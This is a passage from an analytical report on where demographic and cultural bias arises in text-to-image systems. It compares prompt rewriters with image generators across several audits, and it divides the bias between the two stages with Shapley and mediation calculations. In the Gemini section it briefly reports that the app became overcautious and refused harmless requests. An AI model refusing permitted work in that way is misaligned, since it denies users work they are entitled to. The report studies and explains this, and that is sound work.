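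Ferreira's more striking result was that all 40 pastors and judges were white men, despite OpenAI's efforts to diversify. The published prompt for the poet's lecture mentions neither gender nor ethnicity, so the rewriter seems not to have added these attributes, as it often does for short requests. Ferreira concludes that complex prompts bypass the diversification. That fits OpenAI's description of a rewriter that adds detail when a prompt lacks it, but Ferreira also submitted ten scenes in one message and found that repetition makes the pictures more uniform. The experiment can't separate the effect of long prompts from that of long conversations.

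### Rewriting while the image generator stays fixed

Peinl's experiment is a cleaner comparison because the same image generators made pictures from both the original and the rewritten requests. The 41 requests came mostly from earlier research on bias. They covered occupations, traits such as "poor" and "emotional", and men, houses and cars from the United States, Iraq and Ethiopia. Peinl added five historical subjects and five elaborate prompts from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated pictures.

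Four language models, ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, analysed each request for likely biases and rewrote it, and they could write a different prompt for each picture. The image generators were Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL. For each request, every generator produced four pictures from the original wording and four from each language model's version, for a total of 2,460. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the pictures, and Peinl averaged their answers and corrected extreme values by hand.

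The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 14 job prompts. The last column counts the jobs for which no picture showed the under-represented gender.

| Rewriter | Men | Non-white people | Disabled people | Jobs with a gender missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 25.4% | 0% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 53.4% | 56.9% | 7.4% | 1 |
| Claude | 55.9% | 54.4% | 10.3% | 0 |
| Llama | 54.1% | 47.5% | 8.8% | 7 |
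| Mistral | 50.9% | 56.1% | 3.5% | 2 |

Each row covers only about 60 people, so the fall in the overall share of men could be chance. The last column is much more informative. Without a rewriter, the images showed no women for eight jobs and no men for four, and these largely cancelled out in the average. ChatGPT and Llama had almost the same share of men, but with Llama seven jobs showed only one gender, compared with one for ChatGPT. The share of non-white people roughly doubled whichever rewriter was used, which is unlikely to be chance.

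A language model can create one skew while correcting another. The age figures don't support Peinl's claim that all the values became more balanced. With Mistral, the share of young people rose from 45.8% to 61.3%, while the share of middle-aged people fell from 47.5% to 19.4%.

The quality of the rewriting also varied. ChatGPT and Claude usually described traits that a picture can show. Llama, and sometimes Mistral, analysed the bias well but then wrote prompts that merely specified someone "diverse" or replaced a single person with a diverse group. All four also missed some biases. For example, none predicted that the image generators would draw an "emotional person" mostly as a woman, so their prompts varied the age and ethnicity but hardly the gender.

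A good rewritten prompt works only if the image generator follows it. Prompt fidelity, which is how often the picture shows what the rewritten prompt specified, was poor for disabilities. When Claude and Llama wrote prompts for a ballet dancer with a prosthetic leg, Flux drew the dancer fairly well, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the prosthesis but left out the other leg, and Stable Diffusion XL drew two healthy legs. When the prompt described a doctor in a wheelchair, Stable Diffusion XL tended to put the patient in the wheelchair instead. The two newer models placed the doctor correctly when the prompt was explicit, but when it wasn't, all four doctors they drew were middle-aged white men. The disability column in the table therefore depends on the image generator as well as the rewriter.

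The rewriters departed furthest from what the user wanted when the request was already detailed. They removed the gun from a "soldier with a gun" and toned down a "sexy Russian model", though Peinl thought the model had not looked especially sexy before the rewrite. Mistral made all four soldiers women. Peinl suggests telling the language model not to change elaborate prompts. Because of Google's 30-word limit, a developer could not read the rewritten prompt in many of these cases.

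Shorter requests had different problems. Stable Diffusion XL drew four Black men for "thug" and four white men after Mistral rewrote the request, so the set was still uniform. For firefighters, at least one picture in four showed a woman after rewriting. This is still short of an equal share, but well above the real share in Germany, where Peinl puts women at 11% of volunteer firefighters and under 3% of professionals.

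The experiment shows how much a rewriter can change, but not where the original skew arose. The unmodified requests did not pass through a language model, so the skew in those pictures came from the wording or the image generator, and Peinl did not separate the two. Suppose an image generator draws "engineer" as a man 90% of the time. A rewriter that writes "woman" in half its prompts and "man" in the other half can reduce this to 50%, if the generator follows the prompts. The 40-point drop measures how much the rewriter can correct a skew it did not cause.

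It also doesn't show what an ordinary rewriter adds, because Peinl had the language models look for bias. Measuring that would have required another set of prompts in which the models only made the request more vivid.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app became the best-known case of a correction that caused new errors. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to the app that could generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app appeared to refuse requests for white people. Google paused the generation of people. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable".

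Google gave its explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a blog post by the senior vice president who oversaw Search. Google had wanted images of football players, for example, to show people of more than one ethnicity, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

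Raghavan thus blamed the tuning of the Gemini app's image feature, which Google had built on its image model Imagen 2. He also stressed that the app was separate from Google's "underlying AI models". He did not say which component Google had tuned. It could have been a system prompt, a rewriter, the language model itself or a version of Imagen 2.

The word "tuned" could refer to either further training or a change to the prompt. Michigan Public's report called it a "fine-tuning" error, and fine-tuning normally means further training that changes a model. But when OpenAI "tuned" how DALL·E 3 handles people, the version it launched relied only on an edited system prompt.

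Peinl's experiment took its historical requests from the viral posts about Gemini, and the language models handled most of them correctly. But Mistral turned three of four kings of England into women and also asked for a person of colour. A rewriter alone could therefore have caused Gemini's errors, though asking for diversity does not make such errors inevitable.

If Gemini used a rewriter, the rewritten prompts would show whether they specified a Black soldier before the image model drew one. Google did not publish any rewritten prompts or instructions for a rewriter.

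## Comparing the rewritten prompt with the picture: audits of ChatGPT and DALL-E

By early 2025, anyone who made a picture with ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 could copy the rewritten prompt. This let researchers check whether a trait first appeared in the user's prompt, the rewritten prompt or the picture.

The audits use paired coding, in which the auditor saves each rewritten prompt with its picture, records what the text specifies about the person and what the picture shows, and counts the combinations. Suppose a user asks for a librarian and gets a picture of a woman. If the rewritten prompt specifies a woman, her gender came from the rewriter. If it specifies a man, the image generator did not follow the text. If it doesn't specify gender, her gender came from the generator, and the share of women across all such pictures estimates how often the generator defaults to women for prompts of that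 kind.

That last inference is the least certain, because paired coding identifies where a coder first notices a trait. The coder may overlook an implied cue in a text with no gendered words.

### 680 librarians and curators

Spennemann (2025), in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, applied the method to librarians and museum curators. He asked ChatGPT-4o to think about a type of library or museum and the people working there, and then to show "a typical" librarian or curator in front of its interior. He deleted each chat after saving the picture so earlier pictures could not influence later ones. He coded gender, ethnicity and age from each person's appearance in the picture, and asked for a second opinion when an age was unclear. He also checked the rewritten prompts for stated traits and for clothing that suggested a gender.

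| Rewritten prompt | Pictures | Women | Men | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified a woman | 40 | 37 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Specified a man | 39 | 2 | 37 | 94.9% |
| Allowed either a man or a woman | 52 | 24 | 28 | 53.8% |
| Mentioned a tailored suit | 7 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| Mentioned a blazer | 104 | 5 | 99 | 95.2% |
| Mentioned clothing for either gender, such as a cardigan | 26 | 15 | 11 | 42.3% |
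| None of these | 412 | 104 | 308 | 74.8% |
| All | 680 | 187 | 493 | 72.5% |

When ChatGPT chose a gender, it chose women and men equally often, and DALL·E 3 drew the specified gender in 74 of 79 cases. Most of the surplus men come from the 412 prompts in which Spennemann found no gender cue at all. He concluded that DALL·E 3 introduced most of the bias, in the cases where ChatGPT's prompts were unspecific. (Dividing the skew between the two models takes further assumptions and some arithmetic.)

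The 72.5% share of men is 22.5 points above an equal split. Spennemann estimates that women make up about 70% of these professions in English-speaking countries, which would put the 72.5% about 42.5 points above men's actual share of the workforce.

Several percentages in the paper's text conflict with its own table. Spennemann writes that DALL·E 3 drew men for 84.9% of the prompts without a gender cue, but the table's counts, 308 of 412, give 74.8%. He writes that 77.8% of the prompts that specified a gender specified a woman, but 40 of 79 is 50.6%. He reports "blazer" in almost a third of the prompts, but the table lists it in 15%. The sample is 770 pictures in the abstract, 640 in the methods and 680 in the tables.

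The table is more reliable, because its rows and columns add up and Spennemann's later work repeats its count of 79 prompts with a specified gender. Its figure of 50.6% means that ChatGPT had no preference for women when it specified a gender in a rewritten prompt, whereas 77.8% would have meant a strong one.

### The blazers

DALL·E 3 drew men for 99 of the 104 prompts in the "blazer" row (95%), about the same share as when the prompt specified a man. Although "blazer" looks like an implied cue for men, ChatGPT also used it for women. Spennemann had another 200 pictures from requests for women in cultural jobs, and 57 of those prompts included a blazer. He therefore saw the 95% as a sign that DALL·E 3 tends to associate these professionals with men.

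The word "blazer" may have had very little effect, because curators were almost certain to be shown as men with or without one. Most of the blazers probably belonged to curators. The tables in Spennemann's *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (2025) cover a set of 230 curators from March 2025, apparently the same ones, and 97 of the prompts specified a blazer. Spennemann and Robinson later enlarged that set to 350 pictures in *When Generative AI Goes to the Museum* (2025) and found only eight women. Of the original 230 prompts, 123 specified no clothing, so at least 115 of those pictures must show men.

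A fair test would delete "blazer" from the 104 prompts, leave everything else alone and generate the pictures again.

The curators also distort the overall average. If the 680 pictures include all 230 curators, the other 450 show librarians, about 60% of whom are men. In that case, neither the overall 72.5% nor the 74.8% for prompts without a gender cue reflects either profession.

Spennemann ran one small experiment on wording. ChatGPT had written a prompt that offered a curator a "tailored suit or a chic dress with subtle accessories". Of ten pictures made from this prompt, eight showed a man, one a woman and one a mixed pair. Of ten more made with the dress listed first, seven showed a man, one a woman, one a mixed pair and one a pair of men. The order made no visible difference, but a sample of ten pictures per version was too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

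### Age and ethnicity

ChatGPT specified an age in 154 of the 680 prompts, and DALL·E 3 had to choose one for the rest.

| Age in the rewritten prompt | Pictures | Drawn young | Drawn middle-aged | Drawn old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 33 | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| Middle-aged | 96 | 16 | 65 | 15 |
| Old | 25 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| None | 526 | 312 | 179 | 35 |

The two models had different preferences. When ChatGPT specified an age, it was usually middle age (62%). When it didn't, DALL·E 3 drew 59% of the people as young, meaning under 35. (Here too the paper's text departs from the table: it has 67.3% of all the people drawn young, where the table has 51.2%.)

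DALL·E 3 no longer seemed to favor young people when the prompt gave an age. Of the 154 people whose age was specified, it drew 47 at the wrong age, but 29 of those looked too old and only 18 too young. Some of the errors may be Spennemann's rather than DALL·E 3's, since a face near the border between two age brackets could be coded as either. He also doesn't describe any step to keep the coder from knowing what the prompt had specified.

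People in other DALL·E pictures also look young. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) reports that 82% of the people in DALL·E's pictures of science and engineering jobs looked younger than thirty, compared with 29% for the image model Flux.

Ethnicity provides the clearest evidence of bias from the image generator. None of the 680 rewritten prompts mentioned it, yet all but seven people were drawn as white. Of those seven, six looked Asian and one Hispanic. All 200 women in the additional set were also drawn as white. OpenAI had once instructed the rewriter to specify race for subjects such as professions, so by 2025 either OpenAI had dropped that instruction or the rewriter was not following it for requests like these.

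Even here, the prompt's text may have contributed. Spennemann and Robinson noticed that many of the museums resembled the Natural History Museum in London or the Louvre, and a prompt describing such a building could make a white curator more likely. The setting or the job does seem to matter, because about 11% of the 1,612 people DALL·E drew in science and engineering jobs were Asian or other people of colour. About 86% of US librarians and curators are white, so a set of 680 that matched this share would have contained roughly 95 people who weren't white.

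### How closely DALL·E 3 followed the text

Paired coding also measures how closely the pictures follow the prompts. In October 2025, Spennemann checked six attributes in the 200 pictures of women and the 230 of curators, and found that DALL·E 3 got 15.6% of the specified attributes wrong. The table adds up his counts for the two groups.

| Attribute | Times specified | Drawn wrongly | Error rate |
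|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 28 | 37.8% |
| Clothing | 208 | 50 | 24.0% |
| Hair | 34 | 7 | 20.6% |
| Name tag | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Clipboard or tablet | 158 | 12 | 7.6% |
| Glasses | 172 | 7 | 4.1% |
| All | 710 | 111 | 15.6% |

The overall rate depends on which details ChatGPT specified. Nearly half of the 710 specifications concern glasses and clipboards, which DALL·E 3 usually drew correctly. If ChatGPT had specified age more often, the rate would have been worse.

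The figure for age is also the least reliable. ChatGPT-4o estimated the ages in this study, in ten-year brackets, and the error rate depends on when middle age begins. Among the 58 curators whom the prompts described as middle-aged, ChatGPT-4o placed 19 under thirty, 30 in their thirties and nine in their forties. DALL·E 3 therefore got a third of them wrong if middle age starts at thirty, and 84% wrong if it starts at forty. Spennemann's summary lists 30 as right and 20 as wrong, which leaves eight curators unaccounted for.

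Gender was much easier to control, with five errors in 79 pictures in the earlier audit. Rewriting the prompt can therefore balance men and women fairly dependably on DALL·E 3, but using it to vary ages will give mixed results.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. When a prompt described a curator in a blazer, DALL·E 3 drew a suit instead about a third of the time, usually with a waistcoat and tie. It also drew the curator holding a clipboard or tablet in 39 of the 73 curator pictures whose prompts mentioned no clipboard, notebook or tablet. Such additions don't count towards the 15.6%, so a generator could have a perfect fidelity score and still add stereotypes to its pictures.

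### The same image generator with a different rewriter

In one audit, DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of 30 professions. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, requested 50 pictures for each profession through OpenAI's API, during the months when Gemini could not draw people. Women made up 78% of DALL·E 3's chief executives and 82% of its surgeons, whereas 98% of the surgeons drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men.

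The API rewrote every request. "A Doctor" became a description of a South Asian woman with a stethoscope and her hair in a bun. When Hammad and Sowah added that the prompt was complete and should not be modified, the doctor became a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

The most likely explanation is that this rewriter specified women more often than men. If it had specified a gender in every prompt, half women and half men, a generator that follows the specified gender 94% of the time could not have produced 82% women. But Hammad and Sowah published only examples of the prompts, not counts of the genders in them, so the rewriter may also have left gender unspecified in many prompts. They also studied different professions from Spennemann, and some of their percentages, such as 73% women among pilots, cannot come from exactly 50 pictures of one person each.

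The contrast still limits what Spennemann's audit can establish. Only 12% of the rewritten prompts in his data specified a single gender, compared with 75% when Jun asked ChatGPT for "a person". Paired coding will assign most gender choices to the image generator if the rewriter leaves gender open, but nearly all of them to the rewriter if it always specifies gender, even when the image generator is the same.

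The male librarians may not be typical either. Ito and Grimes (2026), in *Occupational identities in the age of generative AI*, collected 94 pictures of librarians from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, using requests in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Women made up 69% of the total, and all three systems drew mostly women. Only 22 of the pictures came from ChatGPT, in versions 4 and 5, and Ito and Grimes did not analyse rewritten prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. It could be the newer models or the request. Ito and Grimes asked for "an image of a librarian" or for a book cover, whereas Spennemann asked for a typical librarian in a particular type of library.

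Ito and Grimes also measured how well two coders agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.76 for gender and 0.70 for race, so even sorting faces into men and women involves some judgement. Spennemann's audit has no comparable check.

### "Make it funnier"

Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, reached a similar conclusion about the image generator with a different method. They studied how the people in a picture change when a user asks ChatGPT to revise it. Saumure told PsyPost that the idea came from an odd result, in which ChatGPT was asked for a funnier version of a picture of a white man driving a car and returned an obese man in oversized glasses.

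In the preregistered experiment, two research assistants who did not know the hypothesis gave ChatGPT 150 descriptions of human activities to illustrate, then asked it to make each picture "funnier". They did this twice, producing 300 originals and 300 funnier versions. The team coded the pictures for race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment.

Women and racial minorities appeared less often in the funnier pictures, while older people, heavier people and people with impaired sight appeared more often. The team also examined the descriptions ChatGPT had written for DALL·E and concluded that the shift came mainly from the image generator.

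The reasoning compares two changes. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the share of rewritten prompts that mention a group before and after the request for humour, and *I*₀ and *I*₁ the share of pictures that show it. The part of the shift that first appears in the picture is

(*I*₁ − *I*₀) − (*T*₁ − *T*₀)

If ChatGPT mentions older people no more often than before but DALL·E draws many more of them, the whole increase counts as the generator's.

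This works only if the coders recognise every relevant cue in the text. A request for humour can lead the rewriter to add details that a list of traits would miss. For example, "a bumbling professor squinting at a map" mentions neither age nor eyesight, but the picture will probably show an older man in thick glasses. A coder looking for stated traits would find none added to the text and attribute the man's age and glasses to the image generator. Submitting the prompt again without "bumbling" and "squinting" would show how much those words contribute.

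The makeup of the original pictures also affects the result. PsyPost reports that only 9.8% of them featured women and none featured a person with a high body weight. The share of heavier people could only rise, so anything that made the pictures more varied would have added some. But more variety can't explain the whole pattern, because women were already rare and became rarer.

Saumure suggests that AI companies may have overcorrected for race and gender, the traits that attract the most criticism, while neglecting age, weight and disability. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the conclusion about the generator. The corrections OpenAI has described for DALL·E 3 worked largely through the rewriter, so an overcorrection should be visible in the rewritten prompts.

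### After DALL·E 3

Both conclusions rest on one company's products and on an image generator that OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT in March 2025. The problem with curators may have outlasted that generator. Of Spennemann and Robinson's 350 pictures, 120 date from September 2025. The full set contains eight women, so at least 112 of those 120 pictures must show men, and all 120 show only white people.

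Spennemann and Robinson treat all 350 pictures as the work of DALL·E and don't compare the two periods, which may have distorted one of their findings. They report that curators in maritime and technology museums look older than those in other museums, but 40 of the 50 pictures for each of these two types of museum come from September. The change of generator could explain the older faces, although science museums have just as many September pictures and their curators don't look older.

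If a new generator draws almost the same mix of people, the old generator's peculiarities can't fully explain that mix. The two generators may have learned from similar photographs, or the language model may have described curators to both in similar ways. Paired coding of the September prompts could help distinguish these explanations.

### When the request names a country

Prompt rewriters that leave a person's gender open can still add many details about a place. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) reports a test in which DALL·E 3 was prompted for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Alsudais labelled 31% of the 1,030 pictures as showing traditional clothing, including some of people jogging or playing soccer.

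The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures that showed traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others. Across all 1,030 pictures, these percentages imply that DALL·E 3 drew traditional clothing about 58% of the time when the rewritten prompt contained the word and 21% when it didn't.

The gap is wide, but the word "traditional" may not have caused all of it. Even without the word, DALL·E 3 may tend to draw traditional clothing for the same countries where the rewriter uses it. The word can also refer to something else, such as a dish the couple is cooking. And half of the pictures with traditional clothing came from prompts without the word, so other wording or the generator must account for those. Alsudais also found traditional clothing in 26% of the pictures from Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro image model, but Google's API returned no rewritten prompts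 to compare them with.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, extended the comparison to Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 as well as DALL·E 3. They wrote 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without a country and in 31 combinations of a language and a place. They then looked for words that a rewriter kept inserting for one place but seldom for others, and scored how far it reduced each place to a few clichés:

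flattening = ½ (prevalence + spread)

Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest, because words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in scenes of every kind. Prompts set in Egypt gained pyramids and sphinxes, and prompts set in Mexico gained sombreros and cactuses.

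Urman and colleagues regard a place as flattened only if both parts of the score are high, but the score is an average, so one high part can make up for a low one. In the Swiss and Nordic settings, only 15–22% of the vocabulary was distinctive, while 77–96% of the prompts contained one of the top ten words. The high scores in these settings therefore reflect repetition more than a narrow vocabulary.

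To compare the pictures with the rewritten prompts, the team had a vision-language model describe every picture. Depending on the system, 33–46% of the terms that distinguished a place in the descriptions had already distinguished it in the rewritten prompts. By the logic of paired coding, more than half of the distinctive content came from the image generators.

The rewriter played a larger role in an experiment on the same data. Urman and colleagues used the scenes set in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They gave the original prompts and the versions written by GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter to two image generators without a rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept all other settings the same. With the rewritten prompts, average flattening in the descriptions of the pictures rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on Flux.

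The individual words are more informative than the scores. "Kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, as did "pub" and "cobblestone" for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the image generators already produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original requests, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

Only the text changed, so the rewriting must have caused these differences. This is stronger evidence than any count of matching words. It also suggests why paired coding can underestimate the rewriter's influence. A phrase like "traditional Indian home" can fill a picture with objects that the text never names, and each will look like the generator's own addition.

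Some of the rise in the experiment's scores may have nothing to do with stereotypes, because the rewritten prompts are longer than the originals and any extra detail adds things to the picture that a description can include. A control group of equally long prompts without clichés would show how much of the rise comes from added detail. The rewriter was a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a larger one might rely less on clichés such as kangaroos. The experiment also used SDXL and Flux in place of GPT-Image-1.5's own image generator, which could respond differently to the same text.

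Urman and colleagues' result is compatible with Spennemann's because they measured different things. Spennemann counted men and women in pictures of two professions, for which ChatGPT usually left gender unspecified. Urman and colleagues looked at requests that named a place, where the rewriter added much more detail, and counted objects, clothes and scenery. A single rewritten prompt could leave a curator's gender to the image generator but specify the scenery, such as snow outside the museum window.

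## Calculating how much each stage contributes

Spennemann's table of 680 librarians and curators shows how often ChatGPT wrote each type of rewritten prompt and how often DALL·E 3 then drew a man. An analyst can use these numbers to divide the surplus of men between the two models, but must first decide what an unbiased version of each model would have done. Spennemann did not make this division. The figures below add new assumptions to his counts, so they illustrate the method and are not a measurement of either model.

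### The share of men as a weighted average

If every rewritten prompt belongs to exactly one type, the share of men in the pictures is

*M* = Σ *wₖ* × *mₖ*

where *wₖ* is the share of prompts that belong to type *k* and *mₖ* is the share of men among the pictures made from them. This is the earlier formula for a chained pipeline, with the individual prompts grouped into types. For example, prompts with no gender cue make up 60.6% of the total and gave 74.8% men, so they contribute 45.3 of the 72.5 percentage points.

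The rewriter alone determines the weights *wₖ*. The shares *mₖ* depend mostly on the image generator, but also on whatever else the rewriter put into prompts of that type.

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, write a similar sum for a single image model, with one weighted term for each value of an attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as gender. They reduce bias by setting the weights themselves, for example to equal shares or to match real employment figures, and adding the selected value to the prompt.

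If ChatGPT had specified a man in half of its prompts for librarians and curators and a woman in the other half, the images would also have been split almost evenly. DALL·E 3 showed men 94.9% of the time when the prompt specified a man and 7.5% of the time when it specified a woman, which implies (94.9 + 7.5) / 2 = 51.2% men overall.

### What the rewriter changed on balance

One way to measure ChatGPT's effect is to compare it with a rewriter that never gives a gender cue. DALL·E 3 drew 74.8% men for the 412 prompts without a cue. If it would have drawn the same share for all 680 prompts without cues, then ChatGPT's cues lowered the share of men by 2.3 points, to 72.5%.

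That small net effect hides larger ones in opposite directions. Each type of prompt changes the overall share by *wₖ* × (*mₖ* − 74.8).

| Rewritten prompt | Share of prompts | Men drawn | Effect on the overall share of men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified a man | 5.7% | 94.9% | +1.2 |
| Mentioned a tailored suit | 1.0% | 100% | +0.3 |
| Mentioned a blazer | 15.3% | 95.2% | +3.1 |
| Specified a woman | 5.9% | 7.5% | −4.0 |
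| Allowed either a man or a woman | 7.6% | 53.8% | −1.6 |
| Mentioned clothing for either gender | 3.8% | 42.3% | −1.2 |
| None of these | 60.6% | 74.8% | 0 |

Before rounding, the first three types add 4.5 points and the next three subtract 6.8. ChatGPT specified men and women about equally often, but specifying a woman had more than three times the effect of specifying a man, because DALL·E 3 would usually have drawn a man anyway. A rewriter that specifies both genders equally often can therefore still change the gender balance of the images if the image model draws one gender more often by default.

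With this many pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about −5 to +0.5 points, so ChatGPT's cues may have had no net effect.

### Swapping one model at a time

The −2.3 points are ChatGPT's effect on a generator that already favours men. A swap test also measures the effect ChatGPT would have on an unbiased generator. With two stages, the test compares four systems, one for each combination of a real or neutral rewriter with a real or neutral generator.

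The neutral models here are imaginary, so the analyst has to define them. The neutral rewriter writes only prompts without a gender cue. The neutral generator always draws the specified gender, draws a man for "tailored suit", and draws men half the time for all other prompts. These definitions use an even split as the reference distribution. The table gives the share of men for each combination.

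| | Neutral generator | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriter | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT | 50.4% | 72.5% |

The 50.4% is 343 men out of 680. The 343 includes the 39 prompts that specified a man, the seven with tailored suits, and half (297) of the 594 prompts that specified neither gender nor a suit.

To explain the 22.5-point surplus, the analyst starts with two neutral models and replaces them one at a time. Replacing the neutral image model with DALL·E 3 first adds 24.8 points, and then replacing the neutral language model with ChatGPT subtracts 2.3. In the other order, ChatGPT adds 0.4 points and DALL·E 3 adds 22.1. Whether ChatGPT slightly increases or reduces the surplus therefore depends only on the order.

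The same problem arises in finance. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give the example of a company that expects to sell 16 units at $2 each but sells 10 at $1. Its revenue forecast of $32 is $22 too high. An analyst who corrects the price first attributes $16 of the error to the price and $6 to the volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to the volume and $10 to the price. The results differ because $6 of the error arises only when both estimates are too high, and the analyst attributes that $6 to whichever estimate is corrected first.

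A shared amount like this is called an interaction. For ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, it is 72.5 − 74.8 − 50.4 + 50.0 = −2.7 points. Much of it arises because a prompt that specifies a gender stops the generator from using its default, which has a larger effect when that default is skewed.

### Averaging over the orders

Mei and Lin recommend working through every order and averaging the results. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For two stages it is simple to calculate:

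- DALL·E 3: (24.76 + 22.06) / 2 = +23.4 points
- ChatGPT: (−2.26 + 0.44) / 2 = −0.9 points

The two shares add up to the full 22.5 points. DALL·E 3's share is larger than the total because ChatGPT's is negative.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among language models that work together. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions the paper lists: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members receive equal shares, a member that never changes the result receives nothing, and if the analyst combines two problems, each member's shares combine in the same way.

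These conditions make the Shapley value a consistent way to divide a total, but it doesn't suit every practical question. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) objects that the ordinary version ignores the order of production and can value a contribution in circumstances that never arise. For example, half of ChatGPT's share here comes from pairing it with a neutral generator that nobody has built.

A developer who must keep DALL·E 3 and is considering a rewriter without gender cues needs the −2.3 figure, which suggests that the change would slightly increase the share of men. A developer who will keep ChatGPT and replace the generator needs the 22.1 figure. The average of −0.9 doesn't estimate the effect of either change.

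The work also grows quickly with the number of stages. Treating the text encoder and the denoising network as separate stages would make three in total, with eight combinations and six orders.

### One word can reverse the result

The calculation so far assumes that a neutral generator would ignore the word "blazer". An analyst could instead treat the word as a male cue that even an unbiased generator would follow, and assume that this generator would draw men for 99 of the 104 blazer prompts, as DALL·E 3 did. ChatGPT paired with a neutral generator would then produce 57.4% men, and ChatGPT's Shapley share would change from −0.9 to +2.5 points.

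Changing the reference distribution can have a similar effect. Spennemann estimates that about 30% of people in these professions are men. If the neutral generator draws 30% men whenever the prompt gives no cue, ChatGPT's share of the bias is slightly positive even when "blazer" doesn't count as a cue.

| Assumptions | Men drawn by ChatGPT with a neutral generator | DALL·E 3's share (points) | ChatGPT's share (points) |
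|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, "blazer" is not a cue | 50.4% | +23.4 | −0.9 |
| Even split, "blazer" is a male cue | 57.4% | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| 30% men, "blazer" is not a cue | 33.0% | +42.1 | +0.4 |

The pictures are the same in every row. If the reference is an even split, ChatGPT's share becomes positive once the neutral generator draws men for more than about 62% of the blazer prompts. No figure is obviously correct, because women wear blazers too, and a generator trained on photographs might reasonably associate blazers with men to some degree.

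DALL·E 3 accounts for at least 89% of the surplus in all three rows, so its larger role does not depend on these choices. This conclusion assumes that Spennemann found every cue for men in the rewritten prompts.

### Direct and indirect effects

Medical researchers face a related problem when a treatment works partly through an intermediate step, called a mediator. They use causal mediation analysis to separate the effect that passes through the mediator from the treatment's direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease, so it is a mediator.

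The natural direct effect is the effect the drug would have if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if patients did not receive the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

For image systems, the user's request can play the part of the drug and a word such as "blazer" the part of the aspirin. Suppose an image generator draws the following shares of men:

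| | No blazer in the prompt | Blazer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 60% | 90% |
| Curator | 90% | 95% |

Suppose also that the rewriter gives blazers to 40% of curators and no librarians. Changing the request from a librarian to a curator then raises the share of men from 60% to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 95 = 92%, a total effect of 32 percentage points.

The direct effect is 30 points, the difference between a curator and a librarian when neither wears a blazer. To find the indirect effect, the analyst keeps the librarians and gives 40% of them blazers, which adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The two effects sum to 42 points, but the total effect is only 32.

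Pearl proved that the parts do add up if the analyst measures one of them from the other starting point. Giving blazers to 40% of the curators then adds only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and 30 + 2 = 32. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect this way. *Causal mediation analysis* describes a split into four parts that reports the interactions separately. The blazers therefore account for 12 points or 2 depending on the definition, much as ChatGPT's share depended on the order of the swaps.

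If the image generator in a chained pipeline receives only the rewritten prompt, the user's request can affect the image only through that prompt. The 30 "direct" points must therefore come from words in the rewritten prompt that the analyst did not treat as the mediator, such as "curator" or a description of a marble hall.

### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the different types of prompt are otherwise comparable. Mediation analysis requires the analyst to account for anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Here, the profession probably influences both, since ChatGPT gave blazers mainly to curators and DALL·E 3 drew almost all curators as men.

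When the baseline is the 123 curators whose prompts mentioned no clothing, at least 115 of whom were men, the blazers raise the overall share of men by at most about 0.3 percentage points, not 3.1. Splitting the data by profession would remove this distortion, but the type of museum or another detail of the setting could cause a similar one.

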